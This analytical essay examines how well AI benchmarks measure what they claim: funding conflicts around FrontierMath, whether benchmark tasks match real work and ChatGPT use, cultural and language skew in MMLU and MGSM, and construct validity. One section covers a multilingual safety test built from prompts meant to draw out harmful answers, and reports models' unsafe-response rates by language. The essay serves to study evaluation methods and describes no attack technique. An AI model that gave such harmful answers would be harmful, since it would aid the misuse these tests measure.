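Cebrian and colleagues' estimates have a serious weakness, because they asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to name the institution and country where each author worked when the paper came out. Baack and colleagues took affiliations from the benchmark papers. If the model had no information about a little-known researcher, it may have guessed a famous university or company, which would make the field look more concentrated than it is. The country figure is probably more reliable, because mistaking one American university for another doesn't change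 the country.

Cebrian and colleagues' main measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, is harder to trust because they report it inconsistently. It runs from 0, when every institution has equal influence, to nearly 1, when one has almost all of it. They give 0.89 for institutions in one place and 0.675 in another, and they also label their chart of countries with 0.889. Google's charitable arm helped fund the study, which used a Google model to produce a ranking that put Google first. Cebrian and colleagues state that the funders had no role in the work.

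They also point out that concentration makes results easier to compare, because everyone uses the same few tests. The fragmented announcements that Baack and colleagues describe lack this advantage, even though a few companies and countries still produce much of the material.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for a benchmark that it then used to promote a model. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main facts. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission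 to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. It had asked for permission to disclose the partnership, and OpenAI granted it shortly before announcing its o3 model on December 20. Fortune (2025) reports that o3 scored a little over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't yet explain who owned the problems or who could see them.

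Many of the mathematicians did not know that OpenAI was involved. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* describes how contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email, supposedly to keep the questions from leaking. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in response to the post in January 2025 and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing OpenAI's funding and its access to the problems. Epoch added in its formal statement that it could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them this, without naming the company.

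Two further details made the 25% score hard to assess. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal. He also wrote as if the set with hidden solutions already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the team was still developing it. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had done its own test. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messages about the hidden-solution set muddled and objected that OpenAI would still own and see the questions in it.

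A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still use them to guide its research. Suppose it trains ten small models with different methods, tests them on FrontierMath and keeps the method that scores highest. Rivals without the problems can't do the same. Several people raised this objection under the LessWrong post. One argued that contributors who had hoped to warn the world about dangerous abilities had instead helped speed up the development of those abilities. Another thought that better public information about AI progress probably outweighed that harm.

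### Did OpenAI's access give it an advantage?

Epoch AI later published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which compares how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions Epoch had withheld. FrontierMath has four tiers of difficulty, and Tier 4 is the hardest.

| | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch kept the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
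| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In the first three tiers, the gap of ten percentage points has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52 \times 0.48}{237} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{53}} \approx 0.075.$$

The usual 95% interval therefore runs from a disadvantage of about 5 points to an advantage of about 25, which is consistent with either no effect or a large one. OpenAI had all the questions in these tiers as well, so the comparison can measure only the benefit of having the solutions.

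Tier 4 provides a cleaner test because Epoch withheld the 20 problems entirely, and OpenAI's model did better on those. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an earlier result in which five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were among those withheld. Both results are decent evidence that seeing the hardest problems didn't give OpenAI a large advantage. They aren't conclusive, because the withheld problems may have been easier, and Epoch ran both tests before it corrected the errors in the benchmark. Testing Google's and Anthropic's models on the same two groups would help to separate difficulty from privileged access.

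Few studies have directly tested whether developers' own benchmarks favour their models. Baack and colleagues counted such benchmarks but didn't compare the makers' models with rival models on them. The experiments with model-written questions are not a substitute for such tests, because a company can favour itself in ways unrelated to writing style, such as choosing tasks on which it already knows its model is strong.

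### Should developers make benchmarks at all?

Developers have good reasons to be involved. They can afford specialists, and because they see millions of people use their models, they know more about common failures than most academics do. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, uses tasks from professionals' work. Epoch's account of its search for a funder suggests that a benchmark on the scale of FrontierMath is hard to fund without a company's help. Excluding developers would probably leave the public with cheaper and easier tests.

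The strongest objection is to a developer controlling too many steps. Paying for questions is much less worrying when someone else chooses them, keeps the answers, runs the test and publishes the score whatever it is. In the original FrontierMath arrangement, Epoch ran its own tests and was free to publish the results, but OpenAI had most of the answers and announced o3's score before Epoch could check it. Outside testers also depend on developers for early access to new models, as Epoch did with GPT-5.4, so they have some reason to stay on good terms with the companies they assess.

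Epoch has since promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they take part, and it now states OpenAI's role alongside FrontierMath results. It is also the sole owner of *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, and Epoch has committed to treating buyers equally and giving no one exclusive access. When the collection launched in July 2026, OpenAI was the only company that had bought the programs.

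## Do the questions represent what people use AI for?

A benchmark with independent authors can still consist of questions that few people would ask an AI system. That is a fault only if someone reads the score as evidence of how well the system handles the questions people do ask. A set of questions can represent only a stated target population, meaning all the tasks or situations that the score is meant to cover. AIME problems, for example, probably represent American competition mathematics well, but they don't represent the requests that accountants send to a chatbot, and nobody wrote them for that purpose.

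### Four ways to choose the questions

Suppose a company's staff sent 100,000 requests to a chatbot last month, and the company wants to know how many of them a new model would handle well. Marking the model's answers to all of them would take too long, so the company has to choose some requests to test.

| Method | What the company does | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Draws 500 requests by lot | Success on the whole month's requests, give or take about 4 percentage points |
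| Stratified sampling | Sorts the requests into groups, such as coding and writing, and draws by lot within each | Success on the whole month's requests, plus a usable figure for small groups |
| Targeted sampling | Asks a manager to pick requests that cover the important topics | Success on a mix that depends on the manager's judgement |
| Convenience sampling | Uses requests that already have a checked answer | Success on requests that are easy to check |

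The company can calculate a margin of error only if it picks the requests at random, not if a manager uses their judgement to choose them. Targeted sampling is still useful because a random draw of 500 requests might include no tax questions, and a mistake about tax could be the most expensive one the model makes.

Random sampling also requires a list to draw from. Makers of public benchmarks rarely have one, because people's requests are private and most have no agreed answer. This helps explain why so few of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling.

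### How the mix changes the score

Imagine a model that succeeds on 90% of coding tasks, 60% of writing tasks and 50% of requests for advice. Its overall score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the score in category $k$ and $w_k$ is that category's share of the total. On a benchmark with 80% coding, 10% writing and 10% advice, the model gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 83%. If the people who use it spend 20% of their requests on coding and 40% on each of the others, the figure is 0.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 50 = 62%. The whole gap of 21 points comes from the mix.

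The mix can also change which model scores higher. Here is the same model beside a second one that is worse at coding and better at everything else.

| | Coding | Writing | Advice | Benchmark mix (80/10/10) | Actual use (20/40/40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 50% | 83% | 62% |
| Model B | 70% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 74% |

Anyone with the category scores can redo this sum with weights that match their own use, which is a good reason to publish the scores. But reweighting corrects only the proportions of the categories. It doesn't help if the writing questions are all about sonnets and the users write emails, and it can't produce a score for advice if the benchmark has no advice questions.

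The category scores also have to be comparable. If the coding score comes from an easy benchmark and the writing score from a hard one, the average partly measures how hard the two benchmarks are. Hudson (2026) ran into this problem in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, which sorts 452 public benchmarks by the kinds of work a bank does. To solve it, Hudson treated each benchmark as a set of matches between models and calculated ratings from the wins and losses, as chess federations do. The ratings show which model is ahead at each kind of work, but not what share of the work it can do. The method also gives more weight, as Hudson acknowledges, to benchmarks that many models have scores on, so a specialised compliance test counts for little even if it is exactly what the bank needs.

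### Benchmarks and the job market

Developers often present agents as tools for work, so the labour market is one reasonable target population. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (2026), compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the labour market. The researchers used O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in 1,016 occupations. It groups the occupations into 23 job families and lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information. The researchers added official employment and pay figures, then had a language model, GPT-5, read benchmark tasks and name the job families and activities each involved.

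Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Some of the neglected fields are also mostly computer work, so the physical nature of many jobs doesn't explain the gap.

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

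The benchmark tasks also mostly involved getting information and working with computers, which account for only 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when the researchers weight each job by how important the activity is to it. Few tasks involved dealing with other people, although most jobs do.

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to describe and a program can check the results. This explanation is plausible, and mathematicians who write problems for AI face the same pressure, but the study didn't test it. In partial defence of the focus on programming, the researchers also mention that software can do work in many other fields, so an agent that writes good code may become more useful to an architect or a manager. The agent would still have to learn what architects and managers need.

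The study covers only agent benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the neglected fields have plenty of simpler tests, so the figure of 0.3% for legal work doesn't mean that nobody tests models on law. They found only two robotics benchmarks that suited their method, and they advise caution about the results for physical work. They analysed 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, taking about 300 from most of the large benchmarks, so a shopping benchmark with 12,251 tasks counts about as much as an office benchmark with 300. A different choice of benchmarks would also have given different shares.

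GPT-5's labels are another source of error. According to the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, with agreement of about 90%, but the appendix describes three people checking 20 tasks from every benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Errors at that rate are far too small to explain why programming dominates, but they are large compared with a share of 0.3%, so the figures for the smallest categories are rough.

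### Work that depends on other people

A task can belong to the right occupation and still leave out much of what makes the job hard. *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton et al., 2026) gives the example of a personnel officer who has to work out employees' official start dates after a merger. The arithmetic is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of the facts conflict, some are confidential, and there is a deadline. A benchmark would typically supply the right documents and ask for the date.

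Barres and colleagues checked 997 benchmarks for such conditions. They classed 522 as prominent because they appeared in industry indices, in papers that leading conferences singled out, or in announcements by at least two big developers. They chose 523 for involving organisations or games, and 48 were in both groups. The table shows how many benchmarks include each condition, according to the benchmarks' own papers.

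| Condition | Example | Prominent | Organisational or game-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | One person's output is another's input | 4% | 32% |
| Scattered or conflicting information | A colleague has the missing fact | 13% | 52% |
| Authority | A manager has to approve a purchase | 5% | 16% |
| Timing | Work stops until someone replies | 7% | 34% |
| Competing interests | A supplier wants a higher price | 8% | 37% |
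| Changing circumstances | The client changes the request halfway | 9% | 34% |
| At least one of these | | 23% | 77% |

Researchers can evidently build such tests, but most prominent benchmarks are of another kind. The share that include any of the conditions has grown, from one of the 49 prominent benchmarks from before 2023 to 42 of the 129 from 2026. Benchmarks that include a condition often use a simple version of it. Of the 66 prominent benchmarks with scattered or conflicting information, 25 just give the agent sources that disagree, and only four require it to get facts from colleagues.

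A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, labeled the benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the labeling for 40 benchmarks, the two runs agreed on 94% of the labels, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is correct. The model read only the papers, not the tasks, so it would have missed an approval step that a paper didn't mention.

There is some evidence that these conditions affect scores. τ²-bench, a customer-service test that Barres helped create, compares an agent that does everything itself with one that must guide a customer through some of the steps. Having to guide the customer lowered the success rate by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Both models date from 2025, so the gap may differ for current ones.

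### What people ask chatbots

People use ChatGPT mostly for things other than work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% a year earlier.

Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and tutoring, made up about 29% of messages. Writing and looking for information each accounted for about 24% by the end of the period. Across the whole sample, 4.2% of messages were about programming and 3% asked for mathematical calculations. Mathematics is much more prominent in the benchmarks that developers report.

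Tutoring and teaching alone made up 10.2% of messages, more than programming and calculation together. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise or translate text they supplied. A representative test of writing would therefore contain many poorly written emails to edit and few requests for a new short story. The responses would also be harder to mark than a numerical answer.

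The newer data look similar. In OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, practical guidance, writing and information-seeking are still the leading uses, and the share of messages that involve images and other media has reached 7.8%. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses continued to follow past trends.

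These figures cover only people with personal ChatGPT accounts. Chatterji and colleagues left out company and university accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who opted out of sharing data for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, also excludes Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understates business and technical use.

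Programming is far more common among Claude users than among ChatGPT users. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding was the top use of Anthropic's chatbot site in February 2026, at 35%. A benchmark full of programming tasks could represent Claude's users fairly well but ChatGPT's very badly. The two groups may become more alike, since Anthropic (2026) describes early users favouring coding and later users bringing a much wider range of tasks.

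Programming's share of AI use also depends on the unit of counting. A request for a pancake recipe and an instruction that takes a coding agent six hours to carry out each count as one message, so counting hours or money instead would give programming a larger share. None of these units is correct for every purpose. A company that wants to please as many customers as possible might count people, while an economist interested in productivity would probably count wages or hours.

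Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, tried to match benchmarks directly to what people use AI for. They used a survey of Danish workers and data on Claude to identify six things that people commonly want from a language model: summaries, technical help, reviews of their work, organised data, new text and information. They could recommend benchmarks for only four of the six. The two researchers made these judgements themselves, so others might sort the same data differently.

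Even perfect data on current use would underrepresent the tasks that models do badly, because people stop asking for them. A test based on last month's messages would therefore contain few of the tasks that a better model could take on next year.

### GDPval: sampling by occupation

OpenAI's GDPval is one of the most serious attempts to base a benchmark's questions on the work people are paid to do. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, selecting occupations with high total pay and mostly computer-based work. Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own jobs. The model receives instructions and reference files and has to produce something a colleague might use, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document. Other experts compare its work with a human professional's.

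*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) analyses one of these tasks in detail. The model plays a manager of US government grants and has to create a document for assessing how risky each applicant is. A good result shows that the model can produce this document from precise instructions. It isn't evidence that the model could manage grants, because nobody in the task uses the document to review an application, asks for changes or approves the outcome.

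GDPval is impressively broad. In the study by Wang and colleagues, its 220 public tasks involved 47.8% of the job families and 58.5% of the work activities, and none of the other 42 benchmarks covered more of either. But it is only partly stratified, and neither stage of selection was random. OpenAI picked the occupations by size, and the professionals chose the tasks by judgement. A professional asked for a good test task may well pick an interesting one with a clear result and leave out routine work such as chasing a missing invoice.

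The public set has five tasks for each occupation, whether the occupation employs thousands of people or millions. The overall average therefore isn't weighted by how many Americans work in each occupation or how much they earn, though anyone with the results for each occupation could reweight them. Five tasks are also far too few to support a claim about a single occupation. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed on at least four of them by chance about 19% of the time.

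OpenAI left manual work out of GDPval, along with tasks that require the model to ask questions or discover what the client wants. Barres and colleagues found that GDPval includes none of their six organisational conditions, because the agent works alone with all the materials it needs. They don't consider GDPval unrealistic. It represents the part of professional work that is done this way.

When GDPval came out in September 2025, OpenAI reported that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71% for its own GPT-5.2. Both figures are now too old to describe the leading models. The 71% is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the model's document at least as good as the human's, not the share of the work in those occupations that the model can do.

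Hua and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers name a work activity, such as inspection or advising, and claim to measure only that. "Healthcare" is too broad a target because it contains many activities that a test will never cover, and "summarisation" is too narrow because nobody's job consists of it. This seems sensible, but a benchmark for inspection would still need a defined population of inspections, because inspecting a bridge design has little in common with inspecting a tax return.

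### Tests that should not resemble ordinary use

Some tests would be worse if they represented typical use. Car makers crash new models into barriers at speed, although very few journeys end in a crash, because a thousand ordinary trips would reveal little about how well the seat belts work.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose 95% of the requests that people send are easy, and two models each handle 98% of those correctly. On the hard 5%, one model succeeds 40% of the time and the other 60%. Their success rates in ordinary use are then

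$$0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 40 = 95.1\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95 \times 98 + 0.05 \times 60 = 96.1\%.$$

A random sample of 1,000 requests would probably not distinguish the two models, because the difference between them is about one percentage point and so is its standard error. A test of 200 hard requests would show a gap of 20 points with a standard error of about five. The unrepresentative test is therefore better for finding out which model is more capable, and it needs fewer requests.

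Narrow tests can also help testers find the cause of a failure. Barres and colleagues, who want more benchmarks set in organisations, accept that testers sometimes have to keep organisational conditions fixed to measure technical skill. If an agent fails to produce a budget because a simulated colleague never replied, testers learn little about its accounting skill.

These tests can show that a model is able to do something. Solving one of Epoch's open mathematics problems, for example, shows that a model can solve a problem of that difficulty at least once, and no sampling is needed to establish this. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with more time or better instructions. Similarly, in tests for rare dangers, a harmful answer shows that the model can give one, but not how often it will do so in use.

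A hard test can help estimate how well an AI handles ordinary use only if the test's makers know how they selected the tasks. In the example above, anyone who knows that hard requests make up 5% of the total can calculate the overall rate from the scores on hard and easy requests. The same calculation isn't possible for Terminal-Bench, because its makers did not record how common its deliberately hard tasks are in programmers' work.

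## Do the questions represent the world's languages, places and people?

A benchmark can cover a sensible mix of tasks and still draw nearly all its people and places from one part of the world. In *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) looked for this in 30 question-answering and reading comprehension benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA. They chose the 20 most cited benchmarks with active leaderboards and the ten others that appeared most often in the reports for 40 popular models.

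All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only, and the exception, XQuAD, is a translation of an English benchmark. People wrote or labeled items for 29 of the benchmarks. Of the 29 papers describing these benchmarks, 17 gave no demographic information about these people, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. The few papers that named a country or region gave the United States, Canada or North America.

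Kraft and colleagues found only one paper that reported steps to address social representation, apparently the one on WinoGrande, a common-sense test that its makers checked for gender bias. The GPQA paper admits that its team did not try to avoid bias and that its question writers tended to call scientists "he". Other teams may have taken steps without reporting them, so these counts measure what researchers report better than what they do.

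### Who and what the questions are about

Kraft and colleagues examined the questions themselves by matching the names in 20 of the datasets to Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looking up each person's gender, occupation and religion and each place's location. Men far outnumbered women in all the benchmarks based on Wikipedia. WinoGrande and HellaSwag, another test of common sense, had the most even ratios of men to women. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data to tell.

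Most locations were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States made up 56% of the location names and the United Kingdom 9%. In StrategyQA, where each answer takes several steps of reasoning, the United States made up 31% and the United Kingdom 15%, followed by Brazil and Japan at 4% each.

The matching was unreliable for some datasets. GSM8K's word problems are mostly about invented people with ordinary first names, yet the program found 602 occupations for them. Many of these probably belong to celebrities with the same names, so I would ignore the finding that GSM8K's men are often athletes and its women entertainers. A simpler check on CommonsenseQA is more convincing. Male words such as "he" and "man" appeared in 179 of the benchmark's questions, while female words such as "she" and "woman" appeared in only 49.

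The right proportions are also unclear. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches in English, so a large share of American topics may reflect fairly well what those people wanted to know, but the same share would be misleading in a test of knowledge about the world.

### How a skew changes a ranking

A skewed set of questions affects a comparison of models only if some models do relatively better on the overrepresented part. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MMLU. For the study, 200 annotators read 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and marked those that required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. By majority vote, 792 of the 2,850 questions (28%) were culturally specific.

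| Subject area | Questions read | Culturally specific |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) |
| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 (5%) |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 (2%) |
| Other | 100 | 64 (64%) |

Of the questions tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of the questions tied to a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1%, only a handful, concerned African culture. That is too few for reweighting to adapt the score to a Kenyan company's needs.

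Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions and on each of the two groups. An average of 3.4 models per language changed rank on the culturally neutral questions, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the culturally specific ones. In German and Spanish, for example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B rose one place on the neutral questions and fell three on the specific ones.

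These figures overstate the effect of culture. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall one more closely. The two groups also differ in subject, with more than half of the specific questions coming from the humanities, compared with a tenth of the neutral ones. A model that is good at history and weak at physics would therefore rank higher on the specific questions for reasons unrelated to culture. The models that tended to gain on the specific questions, Aya Expanse and Command R, come from Cohere, the company that led the study.

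A newer study, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), found much less movement in the rankings. It ran 29 models on MMLU translated into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and their rankings were highly stable across culturally specific and neutral questions. But the largest models were more than 40 times the size of the smallest, and almost any two tests will rank models that unequal in the same order. The conflicting results probably mean that cultural content matters little when one model is far stronger but can decide the order when two are close.

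Scores are more sensitive than rankings to whether questions are culturally specific. A smaller version of Global-MMLU has 200 culturally specific questions and 200 others per language. *The Art of Asking* (2025) reports results on it for five versions of a model. Averaged over English, German and Spanish, all five scored 3 to 7 percentage points lower on the culturally specific questions.

### What translation can fix

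Translating a benchmark lets researchers test a model in other languages and easily compare its scores on the same questions, but the translation has to be right. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* examined MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators put into ten languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which looks like a serious weakness in French.

Most of the gap between the French and English scores came from errors in the test. Reading French number formats correctly raised the French score by 10 points, and repairing the questions raised it by another 8.4. After the same repairs in English, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. One German problem said that each additional glass costs less, instead of every second glass, and another asked how many girls were in the girl scouts instead of how many were not.

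The repair method is biased towards higher scores because the researchers looked for bad translations mainly where most strong models had failed. They would have missed errors that made a problem easier. The mistakes they found were real, though, and some gaps between languages remained after the repairs. OpenAI's smaller GPT OSS 20B scored 81.2% in Swahili and 99.6% in English.

Machine translation can also make a model look better than it is. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones. They suggest that the models had learned Yoruba largely from machine-translated text. If so, a Yoruba speaker who writes naturally would get worse results than the benchmark score implies.

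Even a perfect translation of a question about American law is still a question about American law. To find out how much this matters, Thellmann and colleagues compared translated MMLU with tests that people had written in the local language. They measured agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order and $D$ the number that they put in opposite orders. The highest value, 0.89, was for a test that overlaps with the school curriculum, and means that the two tests agreed on about 94% of pairs. For SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, or agreement on about 75% of pairs.

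Strong models do well on most tests, so some agreement between scores is inevitable. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether the translated score still helped predict a model's other test scores after accounting for its size and how well it read the language. For Skolprov, a collection of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, the translated score explained a further 12.8% of the variation in scores (95% interval 3.8% to 25.3%). For SwedishFacts, it explained no statistically significant further variation. SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice answers, which may account for part of the difference.

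The alternative is to write questions in each language from local sources. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 language groups, with 1,064 questions. Tests of 21 models showed that a model can perform well across languages and still have weak knowledge of the cultures that go with them. However, separately written questions make scores harder to compare across languages. If a model scores 70% on the Thai questions and 50% on the Korean ones, the gap may reflect weaker knowledge of Korea or harder Korean questions.

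When a local test reveals a weakness, the local questions are not always the reason. *ADAGE* (2026) tests reasoning by analogy with questions built separately in each language. The best model scored 41.3% in Amharic, where guessing would give 25%. *ADAGE* presents this as a gap that a translated test would never reveal, but it also attributes the failure to the models' poor grasp of Amharic. If the models can't read Amharic reliably, a good translation of an English test should show that too.

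### Safety tests in ten languages

Translation errors are a particular problem in safety tests, because a model can pass by refusing a request that no longer makes sense, or fail by answering one that has become harmless. In the Stanford study *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of translation errors from real differences between models. They used MultiJail, which has 315 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, each in ten languages.

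The usual measure is the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a model from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big),$$

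where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safe the model is in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much safer or less safe this model is in language $L$ than in English |
| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | Extra difficulty of the language, for all prompts |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language |
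| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 1 and the bracket comes to 2, so the model responds safely 88% of the time. If a bad translation adds 1 to $\tau_{iL}$, this falls to 73%. The formula attributes the drop to the prompt, whereas an ordinary failure rate would attribute it to the model. To separate the terms, the researchers set the three language terms to zero in English and based a common scale on 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages.

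They tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, making 61 configurations, and collected 1.9 million responses. English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all those of DeepSeek and xAI's Grok, although earlier work had led them to expect the most failures in languages with little training text. The Grok configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Results from the same model at different settings are not independent evidence, but the proportion was similar with one setting per model, at six of 16.

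The researchers couldn't explain this reversal. Grok might have refused because it didn't understand the prompts, but a check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of cases. MultiJail's prompts were written in English, so they may work better in English. But GPT models and most of the Claude configurations did not show the reversal on the same prompts. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, though not all of them were the same as on the first. All the models are now old, and many were cheaper versions, so the result doesn't describe today's leading systems, but it is a reason not to assume a pattern.

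Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, but bad translations caused some of the extreme cases. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali reviewed 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American racial slur. The sample is small, but it shows that a correct translation can still change what a safety test measures.

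The formula predicted results well in a language the researchers had left out, where simple averages by language did no better than chance. For a family of models they had left out, looking up past results for each prompt and language worked slightly better than the formula.

### Do the writers' backgrounds cause the skew?

Kraft and colleagues show that North American institutions dominate the author lists and that Western places dominate the questions. They wanted to test statistically whether the two were linked but couldn't, because so few papers describe the people involved. Branford and Kraft come close to saying that the first caused the second when they write that benchmark datasets are likely to reflect the priorities and realities of their creators.

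The source material, rather than the question writers' backgrounds, may explain why so many questions are about men. DROP, a reading test, consists of questions about history articles and summaries of American football games, and almost any writer would produce questions about men from the football summaries. The test's makers chose these sources, and their backgrounds may have influenced that choice. But replacing the question writers would do little good if the new writers used the same sources.

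CommonsenseQA is better evidence that writers affect the content of questions, because its questions needed no particular gender and the writers still used "he" far more often. This suggests a habit among the writers, but it doesn't show that women or people from other countries would have written differently. Kraft and colleagues also cite studies in which annotators' age, gender, education or first language influenced how they labeled data. Those studies are more direct evidence that people's backgrounds affect answer keys than that they affect the choice of topics.

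A comparison of two native Swedish benchmarks suggests that a benchmark's purpose can matter more than its writers' nationality. Thellmann and colleagues counted 97.8% of the questions in SwedishFacts as culturally specific, but only 14.3% of those in Skolprov. Researchers could settle much of this by giving the same instructions and sources to writers in, say, Lagos, Seoul and Seattle, and having people who don't know the writers' locations label the questions.

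### Subjects that depend little on culture

Most of this may be irrelevant to someone who cares mainly about mathematics, since the sum of two prices is the same in every country. The evidence largely supports this view. Singh and colleagues found that very few science and mathematics questions were culturally specific. (Their text gives 30 of 950 and their table 23, but only 23 fits their total of 792.) On the repaired MGSM, the strongest models did almost equally well in all 11 languages.

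The argument applies better to the subject's content than to the test's wording. A word problem about quarters and dimes requires knowledge of American coins, and a model that reads Swahili poorly can fail a problem in Swahili even if it could easily do the arithmetic. The argument also doesn't extend to law, history or everyday advice. Calculations are a small part of what people ask ChatGPT for, so a score that remains valid across countries may reflect little of what people in any of them want.

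MMLU combines culturally specific and culturally neutral subjects in a single average. Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately, so that a good result in physics doesn't hide a poor one in history. A Kenyan user would still learn little about how well a model knows Kenyan history, because the culturally specific questions are mostly American.

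## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Even a single developer can use two different names for what MMLU measures, and the name changes what readers conclude from a score. Anthropic's 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed MMLU under "undergraduate-level knowledge" and GPQA, the set of multiple-choice science questions, under "graduate-level reasoning". The model card for the same model, a technical document with fuller results, listed MMLU under "general reasoning" and GPQA under "graduate level Q&A".

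### From a broad idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers tend to go straight from a broad idea to a set of questions. Social scientists, who have spent more than fifty years measuring disputed ideas such as democracy and ideology, add a step in between. Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from political science, and their main example is text that demeans a social group.

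| Level | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people might mean by the term | Any demeaning text about any group |
| Precise definition | A statement of what to look for | Comparing women, disabled people or people over 40 to animals, objects or diseases |
| Instrument | The procedure for finding it | Instructions for annotators and a rule for adding up their counts |
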